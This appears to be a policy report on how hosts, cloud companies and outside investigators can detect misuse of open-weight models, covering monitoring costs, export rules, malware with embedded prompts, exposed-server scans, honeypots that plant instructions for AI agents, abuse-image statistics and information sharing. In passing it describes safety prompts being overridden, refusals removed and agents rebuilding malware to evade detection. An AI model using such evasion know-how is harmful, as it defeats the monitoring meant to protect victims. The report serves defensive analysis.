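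Even a perfect usage total would not measure misuse. The published totals are equally consistent with a harmful request rate of one in a million, which would mean about 209,000 harmful requests on OpenRouter last year, and a rate of one in 100 million, which would mean about 2,000.

### Why a download is not a user

A model hub can log which files people download, when, and from which network address. If users have to log in, it can also connect each download to an account. But it normally can't observe what happens after the download. Its most visible statistic is the download count, which is 3 million or more a month for gpt-oss-120b. This count can be only loosely related to the number of people who use a model, as the examples below show.

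| What happens in one month | Downloads of the original | People who use the model |
|---|---|---|
| A company's test system fetches a fresh copy 50 times a day | 1,500 | Perhaps none |
| A hobbyist downloads the model and never opens it | 1 | 0 |
| A hospital downloads it once for its staff | 1 | 2,000 |
| A host downloads it once and serves it to customers | 1 | 100,000 |
| A student downloads a compressed version that someone else published | 0 | 1 |

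The count can therefore be far too high or far too low, and no single correction factor would fix it. A sudden jump may mean that many people have started using a model, or that one company has changed how it tests software.

Copies of a model make its usage harder to measure. Other people publish compressed or retrained versions under new names, each with its own download count. Mirrors, which are copies on other websites, have separate records or none, and people also pass files directly to one another. Adding up every public count would still miss the direct transfers, and would count someone three times if they downloaded three versions and kept one.

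Hubs are better placed to observe supply. A hub can notice that someone has published a version of a model with its refusals removed, count its downloads and take it down. Removing it could make the altered model harder to find, especially for people who couldn't have made it themselves. But the hub can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, or tell how many of them were downloaded for research.

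### Detection methods a host could borrow

Most methods that API providers use would also work at a host, because they depend on text and account records rather than on who developed the model. A host's choice of methods depends mainly on which data it is willing to store.

| Method | What the company has to keep | Could a host use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session monitor | Nothing after the session | Yes, even with zero data retention |
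| Account linkage | Payment, network and timing records | Yes, for customers who deal with it directly |
| Clustering, as in Clio | A large sample of text or summaries | Only if it stores them |
| Online monitor | Suspicious texts, their scores and the cluster centres | Only if it can keep those texts |
| Magnet | A list of yes-or-no entries for each user | Yes, without keeping the text |

Magnet may suit a host that has promised to store little, because the host could update each user's list at the end of a session and then delete the text. If each list covered 20 capabilities, the lists for a million users would take up about 2.5 megabytes. They would still be sensitive, since they show what each user obtained, and the host would have to tell its customers about them. If the traffic comes through a router, the router would be a better place to keep the lists, because it can link requests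 from the same account.

A host could use the same monitoring method but would probably have to adjust the settings. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of the open-weight use on OpenRouter in 2025 was role-play and storytelling, so a monitor tuned on programming sessions might flag a lot of crime fiction. The host would need to test the monitor on its own traffic, which is difficult if it has promised not to keep any.

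### Why a host may not look

Open-weight models are cheap, which leaves hosts little money per token for monitoring. According to OpenRouter, users paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens on agentic keys and $0.41 on human keys in the week of November 9. If a monitor cost $0.01 per million tokens, checking everything would use up about 8% of what users pay on agentic keys and 2% on human keys. The host could save some of this by not rereading text that an agent has already sent. But the average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November, so the cost of monitoring has to fall just as fast to stay affordable.

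Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. At the online monitor's error rate in tests, a host with 100,000 conversations a day would need about 15 full-time reviewers just to handle the false alarms. Anthropic can spread the cost of its investigators over a very large business, but a small host may have no one who knows how to recognise an espionage campaign.

A small host also has less traffic to learn from, and its normal traffic may change quickly. Tencent's model Hy4 flash came out on November 16, and in early December its weekly traffic on OpenRouter fell by 65%, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. If customers can leave a model that fast for ordinary reasons, a host can't conclude much when an account suddenly stops sending requests.

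Hosts also have weak commercial incentives to monitor usage. Most of the harm from a fraud campaign falls on its victims, while the host earns money from every token. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to hosts that store nothing, so a host that began keeping text for safety would immediately lose some potential traffic. OpenRouter might also choose the host less often if monitoring made it slower or more expensive.

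A host has reason to check who is paying, because stolen cards lead to refunds and a customer whose API key has been stolen may refuse to pay the bill. These checks can expose some criminals, but they are designed to protect the host's revenue, so they could miss someone who uses a model for fraud but pays on time.

Routers might change these incentives. OpenRouter had 131 inference providers by November 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. If it sent traffic only to hosts that ran an agreed set of checks, hosts that refused would lose business. Customers could still go directly to a host that didn't monitor, so this would work best if several routers and large hosts adopted the same rule.

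### Identifying the customers of rented computing

A user who doesn't want a host to process their text can rent a machine and install the model on it. The cloud company then knows which account paid, which chips it used and for how long, and how much data moved in and out. It doesn't usually monitor what its customers' programs are doing, and businesses would be reluctant to rent from it if it did. The most it can readily do beyond this is learn more about who the customer is.

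Banks verify a client's identity and find out who owns the company behind an account, a practice known as "know your customer". The US government has begun to require something similar for advanced chips. A January rule on exports of certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. It also requires licence applicants to list remote users who are located, or have parent companies located, in places such as China, Iran and Russia.

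A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The bureau had concluded that renting out computing power was not an export.

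The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These foreign companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

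Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A data centre in Norway that planned to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary would exceed it.

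The firm says the limit also applies across "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one. A data centre that needed no licence when its chips arrived may need one later if it changes whom it serves. These details could still change. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and how it adds sites together.

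### What the rule could reveal about misuse

The rule could help cloud companies link accounts. If a company learns that three apparently unrelated customers have the same parent, it can examine their accounts together. Ownership checks are also a reasonable response to shell companies like the one MiniMax used to run its reseller. But a customer can give false information, and the rule requires checks on who receives the computing power, not on each prompt.

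It will probably miss most small operations. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could hold the 1.4-terabyte compressed version of Kimi K3. Their combined rating is about 284,000, or 2.4% of the threshold. A gang that rented three servers with eight chips each could run one of the largest open-weight models and stay far below the threshold. The new control on remote access also doesn't cover a fraudster whose company is based in the United States or France.

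The rule is instead meant to prevent companies in countries of concern from using large amounts of American computing power to train and run advanced models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says could support cyber-espionage and weapons development. Refusing a licence could make such work harder whether or not anyone observes it. That may be valuable, but it gives defenders little information about what people do with the computing power that remains available.

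Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented chips are a plausible chokepoint for large training runs, which need thousands of them, but a much worse one for everyday misuse. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the same chips serve many legitimate customers.

### Why chip hours don't show what someone asked

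A bill for rented computing might record that a customer used one chip for an hour. To generate text, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. If *N* is the number of parameters in use and *T* the number of tokens, the total computation is approximately

*C* = 2*NT*.

Suppose the chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second. In an hour it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, enough to generate 22.5 million tokens with a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. A model that uses a tenth as many could generate 225 million. So without knowing which model was running, the cloud company can't estimate the amount of text to within a factor of ten. The customer may instead have spent the hour training a model, rendering a film or simulating the weather.

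The formula doesn't account for meaning. A letter of condolence and a fraudulent email of the same length take about the same computation on the same model, as do a harmless security test and a real intrusion with the same number of steps. More precise records of chip use would improve estimates of volume but wouldn't distinguish these cases.

A cloud company's rental records become much more useful when someone else has found evidence of an attack. If a victim knows the attacking server's address and the time of the attack, the company can look up which customer was renting that machine. It may then find other machines on the same account, even though nothing in its records had looked suspicious before.

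## Traces of open-weight misuse that outsiders can find

A victim or investigator can give a cloud company the address of an attacking server only after noticing signs of an attack. When the attacker runs a model privately, outsiders can notice only what the attack leaves on other people's machines or on the public internet, such as a malicious file, an advertisement or an illegal image. Security companies, charities and victims can find these traces without access to anyone's conversations.

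### Prompts inside malware

In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them. PromptLock contained fixed prompts that it sent to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. The model wrote short scripts, which PromptLock ran to search the victim's files, copy some of them out and encrypt them. No request went to OpenAI, but ESET could read the prompts because they were in the program itself.

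ESET found the PromptLock samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. ESET had seen no attacks that used the program and thought it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days after its announcement that the program was a research prototype from New York University. In *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, a university spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that a sample had gone onto VirusTotal and ESET had picked it up by mistake.

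Analysts could work out the model, the prompts and the method from the file, but not who had written it or why. They learned that only because the researchers who wrote it came forward, which a criminal would not do. A demonstration can also end up in statistics about misuse. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, although the prototype harmed no one.

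Malware of this kind is also harder to recognise by its files. ThaiCERT warns in *PromptLock* that technical traces such as file hashes may vary each time the program runs, because the model writes new code. The malware's prompts are fixed, so defenders can search for those instead.

Google has found criminals and spies using AI-based malware. Geller (2025) reported in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that the company had discovered at least five families of it. According to Larsen, in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, the Russian hacking group APT28 used one of these, PROMPTSTEAL, in live operations, while another, PROMPTFLUX, was still experimental. PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's API, so Hugging Face was in a position to cut off its access.

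The Android malware PROMPTSPY sent descriptions of a phone's screen to Gemini and received instructions on where to tap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) says that Google disabled the assets associated with the activity. If the malware had used a model on the attacker's own server, Google could still have blocked the app on Android phones, but it would have had no account to close.

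Five malware families are a very small part of the misuse Google describes. Attackers most often use models as other people do, to research a subject or fix a problem. An attacker who asks a private model to explain an error message and then corrects the malware by hand leaves no prompt in the finished file.

### Signs that a model wrote something

Investigators sometimes infer AI use from the style of code. In the May report, Google described a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool. The script exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It contained many tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score, and its layout resembled a textbook example. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model and did not believe it was Gemini, but did not name another model. Although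 the script is good evidence of AI use, it doesn't show whether the model's weights were public.

Other malware contained large amounts of harmless code that apparently served as camouflage. Google Threat Intelligence Group found 32 separate queries about the computer's daylight saving time in one family, LONGSTREAM. Comments in the code of another, CANFAIL, described certain blocks as unused. A more careful programmer might have removed these conspicuous mistakes.

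Researchers can also try to identify which model wrote a text by comparing it with samples from several models, since each has characteristic vocabulary, punctuation and layout. But a user who controls the weights can change these patterns by retraining the model. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can also cause errors. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of training Qwen models on Claude's answers, and a model trained that way may write somewhat like Claude. Even a correct match does not show which of the model's many users produced the text.

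A watermark is a pattern that someone adds to the output on purpose. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a method that changes how the software chooses each token. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key to put a share γ of all possible tokens on a "green" list, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the test score is

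*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose half of all tokens are green at each step, and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones instead of the expected 100. Then *z* is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 90,000 times. If someone rewords the text and the count drops to 115, *z* falls to 2.1, which unmarked text would reach about once in 60 times. A teacher who used 2.1 as the threshold would wrongly flag several essays out of a few hundred honest ones.

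An API provider can watermark text on its own servers, and customers can weaken the watermark only by changing the text afterwards. With an open-weight model, the user's own software chooses the tokens, so that software has to add the watermark. A developer could instead train the model to produce watermarked text itself, but further training can weaken the watermark, just as it weakens refusals. Watermarks on open-weight models are therefore most useful for identifying text from people who don't mind having it labelled.

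### Scanning for exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that slightly over 30% of these servers were in China.

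An exposed server lists its models and their capabilities, so the researchers could count these without reading anyone's conversations. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and about 48% of the servers advertised that their models could operate other software. Most models were fairly small. The study is much better evidence than any download count of which models people run on ordinary hardware.

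The total of 175,108 overstates how many servers were available at any one time. The researchers observed 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 servers accounted for 76% of all observations.

Only a few servers gave any hint of their purpose. SentinelLABS found a standard "uncensored" prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety rules, on at least 201 servers, or about 0.1%. There may be more, because it could find only the prompts that servers revealed. But 201 is not a minimum for misuse, since a novelist may use the same prompt to write a violent scene. The count also misses fraudsters who use ordinary models to write polite business emails.

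The servers in the scan also differ from the ones an investigator most wants to find, because someone planning a crime has good reason to keep a server private. The owner of an exposed server may be the victim, since strangers can use the model without logging in while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could produce spam this way, but does not measure how often they do.

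About a third of the servers ran on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can contact a customer or shut a machine down. Another third were on telecom and home networks, where an investigator may have no one to contact. The researchers could not classify the network type for 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method.

### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy machine that looks vulnerable but has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who connects to it is suspect. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of the non-profit Palisade Research adapted one to detect AI agents. They planted instructions that a conventional attack program would ignore but a language model might follow. They also measured the time between commands, because an agent usually responds faster than a person. In about three months, they recorded more than 8 million attempted attacks, of which eight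 appeared to come from AI agents.

That rate, about one in a million, is probably a poor guide to late 2026, because agents have become far more capable. In November, Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. This should make automated attacks easier for defenders to notice, at least until attackers have a reason to slow them down.

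Decoys mostly attract attackers who try every machine they can reach. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign targeted particular organisations, so a decoy elsewhere on the internet would probably never have detected it. A decoy also can't reliably show whether an agent uses a closed or an open-weight model. But it can record an attacker looking for a way in before any real victim has lost anything, and most other traces appear later than that.

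### Forums and model listings

Criminals advertise AI tools to one another, and researchers can read the advertisements but can't easily check whether the claims are true. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes Xanthorox, a toolkit whose sellers presented it as a custom-made offensive AI. Google found that it ran on open-source tools and public models, including Gemini. An analyst who trusted the advertisement would have counted it as a private criminal model, even though part of its traffic went to an API provider that could monitor it.

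Public listings of altered models are more reliable, because anyone can inspect the files. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell searched model-sharing sites for image models adapted to depict particular people. They found almost 35,000, with nearly 15 million downloads in total, and 96% depicted women. Some users may have made harmless pictures or downloaded the same file several times, so the study measures supply much better than harm. Still, a site can remove a listing before the next person downloads it, whereas a victim's complaint comes after someone has made the picture.

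### The longest record

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, started monitoring AI-generated imagery in early 2023. Its figures are probably the longest continuous record of a harm in which open models play a large part. But they don't isolate open-model misuse, because the published totals don't identify the model behind each item.

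IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* draws on reports from the public, industry and police, and on the charity's own searches. Analysts assess each item under British law. As IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains, the law treats an AI image like a photograph if no one could tell it from a real one. The IWF adds such images to lists that companies use to block known copies. It counts cartoons and other unrealistic images separately, as "prohibited" material. One report may lead to a single image or to hundreds, so the numbers of reports and items can follow different trends.

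| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | About +15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |

The figures for reports and videos come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the 2024 totals for all items and for still images were calculated by subtraction. Depending on which figure they used, someone could say that the problem more than doubled, grew modestly or, for still images, shrank by a third. The fall in still images probably doesn't mean that offenders lost interest. Several open-source video models came out in 2025, and the IWF's analysts noticed offenders moving from images to video, although the charity doesn't record this systematically.

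The 2026 figures also need careful reading. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF had identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The annual report gives 4,586 for 2025, which would make the increase 38%. *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (InternetUA, 2026), citing The Guardian, notes that the 2026 figure covers only still images. The monthly average was about 1,050 in early 2026, against 380 in 2025 and 580 in 2024. The early 2026 rate was therefore nearly three times the 2025 rate but only about 1.8 times the 2024 rate, because 2025 was an unusually low year for still images.

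The IWF says that all of these totals also depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. If analysts discovered one large forum, the count could jump without any change in what offenders made. Images that no one shares never enter the count. As the technology improves and AI images lose the polished look that used to distinguish them, analysts may mistake more of them for photographs, which would lower the AI total. The IWF classed only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025 as AI-generated, and that share is probably somewhat too low for this reason.

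Reports from victims provide a partly separate measure. Children in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove, and since 2025 they have been able to say if they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 397 reports of suspected fakes for 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports involved material that met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that "fake" includes ordinary image editing, so not all of these reports involve AI. Some of the increase may also come from more children learning that the service exists. Still, these reports don't depend on where the IWF's analysts search, so their rise makes it less likely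 that the increase in AI images is only due to more intensive searching.

There is no comparable record of fraud or espionage. Anyone who finds an illegal image has evidence of the crime, but a fraudulent email looks like any other email until someone loses money. Even then, the victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote it.

### Compared with a provider's records

| Evidence | Delay | Coverage | Attribution | Ability to intervene |
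|---|---|---|---|---|
| API provider's records | Moments to months | All use of its own service, if it keeps the text | Account, payment and network details | Can refuse requests, close accounts and warn victims |
| Malware | Until someone obtains a sample | Only malware that contains prompts or other signs of AI | Sometimes the model, seldom the author | Security companies can block known copies |
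| Exposed-server scans | Days to months | Only servers open to the internet | Network, often not the owner | Cloud companies can act; home servers are harder to reach |
| Decoys | Seconds | Only attackers who find the decoy | Network address, seldom the model | Can warn others about the address |
| Model listings | Days to months | Public listings only | The uploader's account | The site can remove the listing |
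| Illegal images and victim reports | Often after the harm | Only what people find or report | Seldom the model or the user | Websites can remove copies |

Providers sometimes discover an operation late too, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign, but their records can include the preparation for it. Anthropic could read the northern Yemen group's design work on guided weapons and the Russian procurement user's search for suppliers, both from before anyone used the finished product. If the group and the procurement user had used a private model, the traces visible to outsiders might have been a rocket test and some customs records.

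Most traces that outsiders find come from something an offender has already made or done. Decoys and model listings are exceptions, and so is Google's discovery of the two-factor exploit while criminals were still planning to use it on a large scale. Google says its discovery may have prevented the attack.

This delay also affects how people judge open-weight models from public events. Lambert points to an exponential rise in reported software vulnerabilities. The rise is good evidence that people are finding more flaws, but it doesn't show how much open-weight models have contributed to attacks, because a published vulnerability doesn't indicate whether an attacker or a defender found it first, or which model they used.

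### Checkpoints outside AI

Some preparation for misuse requires things that a model can't supply. A biologist can ask a private model for advice without leaving a record, but laboratories usually buy custom DNA from manufacturers. Before filling an order, many of these companies compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches one of these, staff can ask what the DNA is for and whether the laboratory is authorised to work with it. The check works equally well whether the customer got the idea from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

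DNA screening has some of the same weaknesses as API monitoring. Each manufacturer knows only its own orders, so companies would have to compare records to find a pattern spread across several of them. Screening also produces false alarms, because vaccine researchers order some of the same sequences as people with bad intentions. Some manufacturers don't screen at all, so a customer whom one company turns away may be able to order from another.

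AI can make the screening harder. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used open-source protein design tools to create altered versions of proteins of concern on a computer, and found that existing screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers could help repair the screening because, unlike private copies of a model, it is run by a few companies that can update their software.

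Other crimes also involve steps that someone can check. A supplier of specialist sensors can ask who will use them, and a bank can delay a suspicious transfer whether a person or a model wrote the email that prompted it. Hacking has fewer physical steps, so there is less to check. The nearest equivalent is to repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, as Google tried to do when it told the maker of the administration tool about the two-factor exploit.

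## What companies share about misuse today

Google's warning about the two-factor exploit was useful because the tool's maker could fix the flaw. Other companies share information about AI misuse through published case reports, indicators (technical traces such as domains, IP addresses and file hashes), direct notices, and hashes of known abuse images. How a recipient can use this information depends largely on what data it has kept for comparison.

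### Reports, indicators and direct notices

A case report describes how an operation worked so that others can look for the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven case reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025. Anthropic published three in 2025, followed by a long report in September 2026.

One case in that report concerns a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, changed the records that direct guests' internet traffic, and offered the guests malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July. Anthropic could add how the group used Claude to build and run its tools. A hotel Wi-Fi company that read either report could check whether anyone had altered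 its own records. But reports are slow, and some of the information in Anthropic's was about nine months old because it covered activity going back to December 2025.

Indicators are quicker to use. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal sold stolen card records through a domain that imitated the French national police. An API provider that receives this domain can search its stored conversations and examine the accounts that mention it. An inference host that stores no text can't do this, although any company can check whether its computers have connected to the domain.

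Indicators can also go out of date quickly. The Russian group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Each rebuilt file has a new hash, so a list of old hashes would catch only old copies.

A direct notice goes privately to a company that may be affected. When Anthropic told other AI companies about the biology research platform, the competitor that had received the redirected questions could look for the platform's account. The competitor could also learn from the notice that Claude would have refused those questions.

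### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement, which all six companies signed in March 2025, to share three kinds of information. The Forum had already helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

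| Category | Examples | What a recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data | Test its own model for the same weakness |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, cyber indicators | Search its accounts for the same attacker |
| Capabilities of concern | Skill at hacking or at tasks related to biological weapons | Test its own model for the same skill |

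The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety that are unique to the most advanced models, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. It defines "threats" as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, so the fake dating apps and invented news sites would probably fall outside it unless the operators had also used a jailbreak or broken into accounts.

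The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a narrow scope keeps the information useful to the specialists who receive it. That is reasonable, since too many weak leads would waste their time. The brief also lists nine permitted uses of the information, such as profiling attackers and improving monitoring. The list doesn't include banning customers, although a member could use shared information to improve its monitor and then ban the accounts that the monitor finds.

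The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't describe any in detail or publish a count of what members shared. Outsiders can't tell how much the six companies exchange, whether it includes account details, or whether one member contributes nearly everything.

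Some members, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, publish open weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host other companies' open-weight models on their cloud services, but the Forum doesn't say whether the teams that run those services receive the shared information. The members don't include specialist inference hosts such as Fireworks, routers such as OpenRouter, or any of the Chinese companies that develop many of the strongest open-weight models. Schnabel and Crane (2026) also note in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that SpaceXAI, startups and smaller companies are absent.

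The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so a small host may have to wait to be included. If a member bans a group that then moves to an open-weight model, the new host gets no warning under the agreement.

### The exchange on distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect illicit distillation. For example, if Anthropic found a group of accounts that shared a few payment cards, OpenAI could check whether any of its own customers used the same cards.

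It isn't public whether the companies share card details, network addresses and prompts, or only general descriptions of how distillers behave. There are no published results either. Alibaba's largest known campaign against Claude began in May, after the exchange started. Nobody knows how large the campaign would have been without the exchange, or what the exchange prevented at OpenAI and Google, so the campaign doesn't show that sharing failed.

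The three participants accuse several leading open-weight developers of distillation, which makes it awkward to share information about other threats with those developers. Moonshot, for instance, runs its own API and could benefit from a warning about a criminal group, but the Forum's members have good reason not to show it how they detect suspicious accounts.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole added that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". This suggests that the companies were still unsure what they could legally share.

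### How hash matching works

Companies have much longer experience of sharing data about images of child sexual abuse. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. An analyst at an organisation such as the Internet Watch Foundation confirms that an image is illegal.
2. Software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image, and the organisation adds it to a shared list.
3. A company calculates the hash of each image its users upload and compares it with the list.
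4. If the hashes match, the company can block the image and report it. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

A company can therefore recognise an illegal image without ever having a copy of it.

A perceptual hash changes only a little when someone resizes or compresses an image, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta released publicly, has 256 bits, and a common rule treats two images as a match if no more than 31 of them differ. Two random hashes would differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8, so a chance match would be at least 12 standard deviations below the average. Real images aren't random, and those with little detail can produce similar hashes, so false matches still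 happen.

Hash matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC between January and June 2026, or 84%. A classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced another 2,018, and 193 concerned other harms such as grooming. These categories do not account for the other 254 reports. The total excludes illegal images that both methods missed, so the 84% does not measure the share of all uploaded illegal images that hash matching caught.

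Hash matching also works no matter which model produced the image. If someone makes an illegal picture with an open-weight model on private hardware, websites can block copies once an analyst has found it and added its hash to the list. Until then, the picture won't match anything on the list, and a person can generate new ones much faster than analysts can find them.

### Why prompts are harder to match

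Text is much easier than an image to change without losing what matters. "Where is my parcel?" and "Has my parcel arrived?" mean nearly the same thing but have unrelated cryptographic hashes. A ten-word request in which each word has two suitable synonyms can be written in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways without changing the word order, and a list of known prompts would miss nearly all of them.

Comparing embeddings can find requests with similar meanings, but it also finds innocent people interested in the same subject. A match with a known prompt is at most a reason to investigate, unlike a match with a known abuse image, which is strong evidence of a crime.

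Exact matching works for text that a program repeats unchanged. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request it sent to Claude, and some malware contains fixed prompts. A provider could share a hash of such text without revealing the text itself, and others could check their own traffic for a match. The hash would work until the program's operator changed the wording.

### Competition law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Telling a rival about a jailbreak carries little risk, but agreeing to refuse the same customers is riskier because a court might consider it a boycott. The distillation exchange is especially sensitive because the customers the companies want to exclude are also their competitors. The companies would face less legal risk if they shared evidence and each decided independently whom to ban.

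A good motive alone doesn't justify restricting competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding among engineers was justified because it protected public safety. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason not to let officials trade off competition against safety.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people assume. A company can ask the antitrust agencies for guidance, but Schnabel and Crane point out that this often takes months. The wait may be worthwhile for a standing arrangement, but a company can't wait months to share an indicator that will be useless by the next day.

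In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption for companies that exchange information about AI security risks. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* in the U.S. House of Representatives would have applied to "non-Federal entities", a term broad enough to include open-weight developers and inference hosts. It would also have covered agreements to reduce risks through delay, which are far more controversial than exchanging information.

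Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July that would instead create an affirmative defence. A company could still face a lawsuit, but would win if it proved it acted in good faith and only to address a covered security risk. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), current law protects sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent protection for AI threats. The summary refers to "AI developers", which may exclude companies that host models but don't develop them.

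The companies' wider requests have made this harder. AI companies asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November, most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Their objections are much weaker against exchanging malicious domains, but lawmakers may reject both if one proposal combines them.

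### Cyber-threat protections and privacy law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat, such as malicious domains, with the federal government or each other. The act doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so a company that hosts an open model could use it too.

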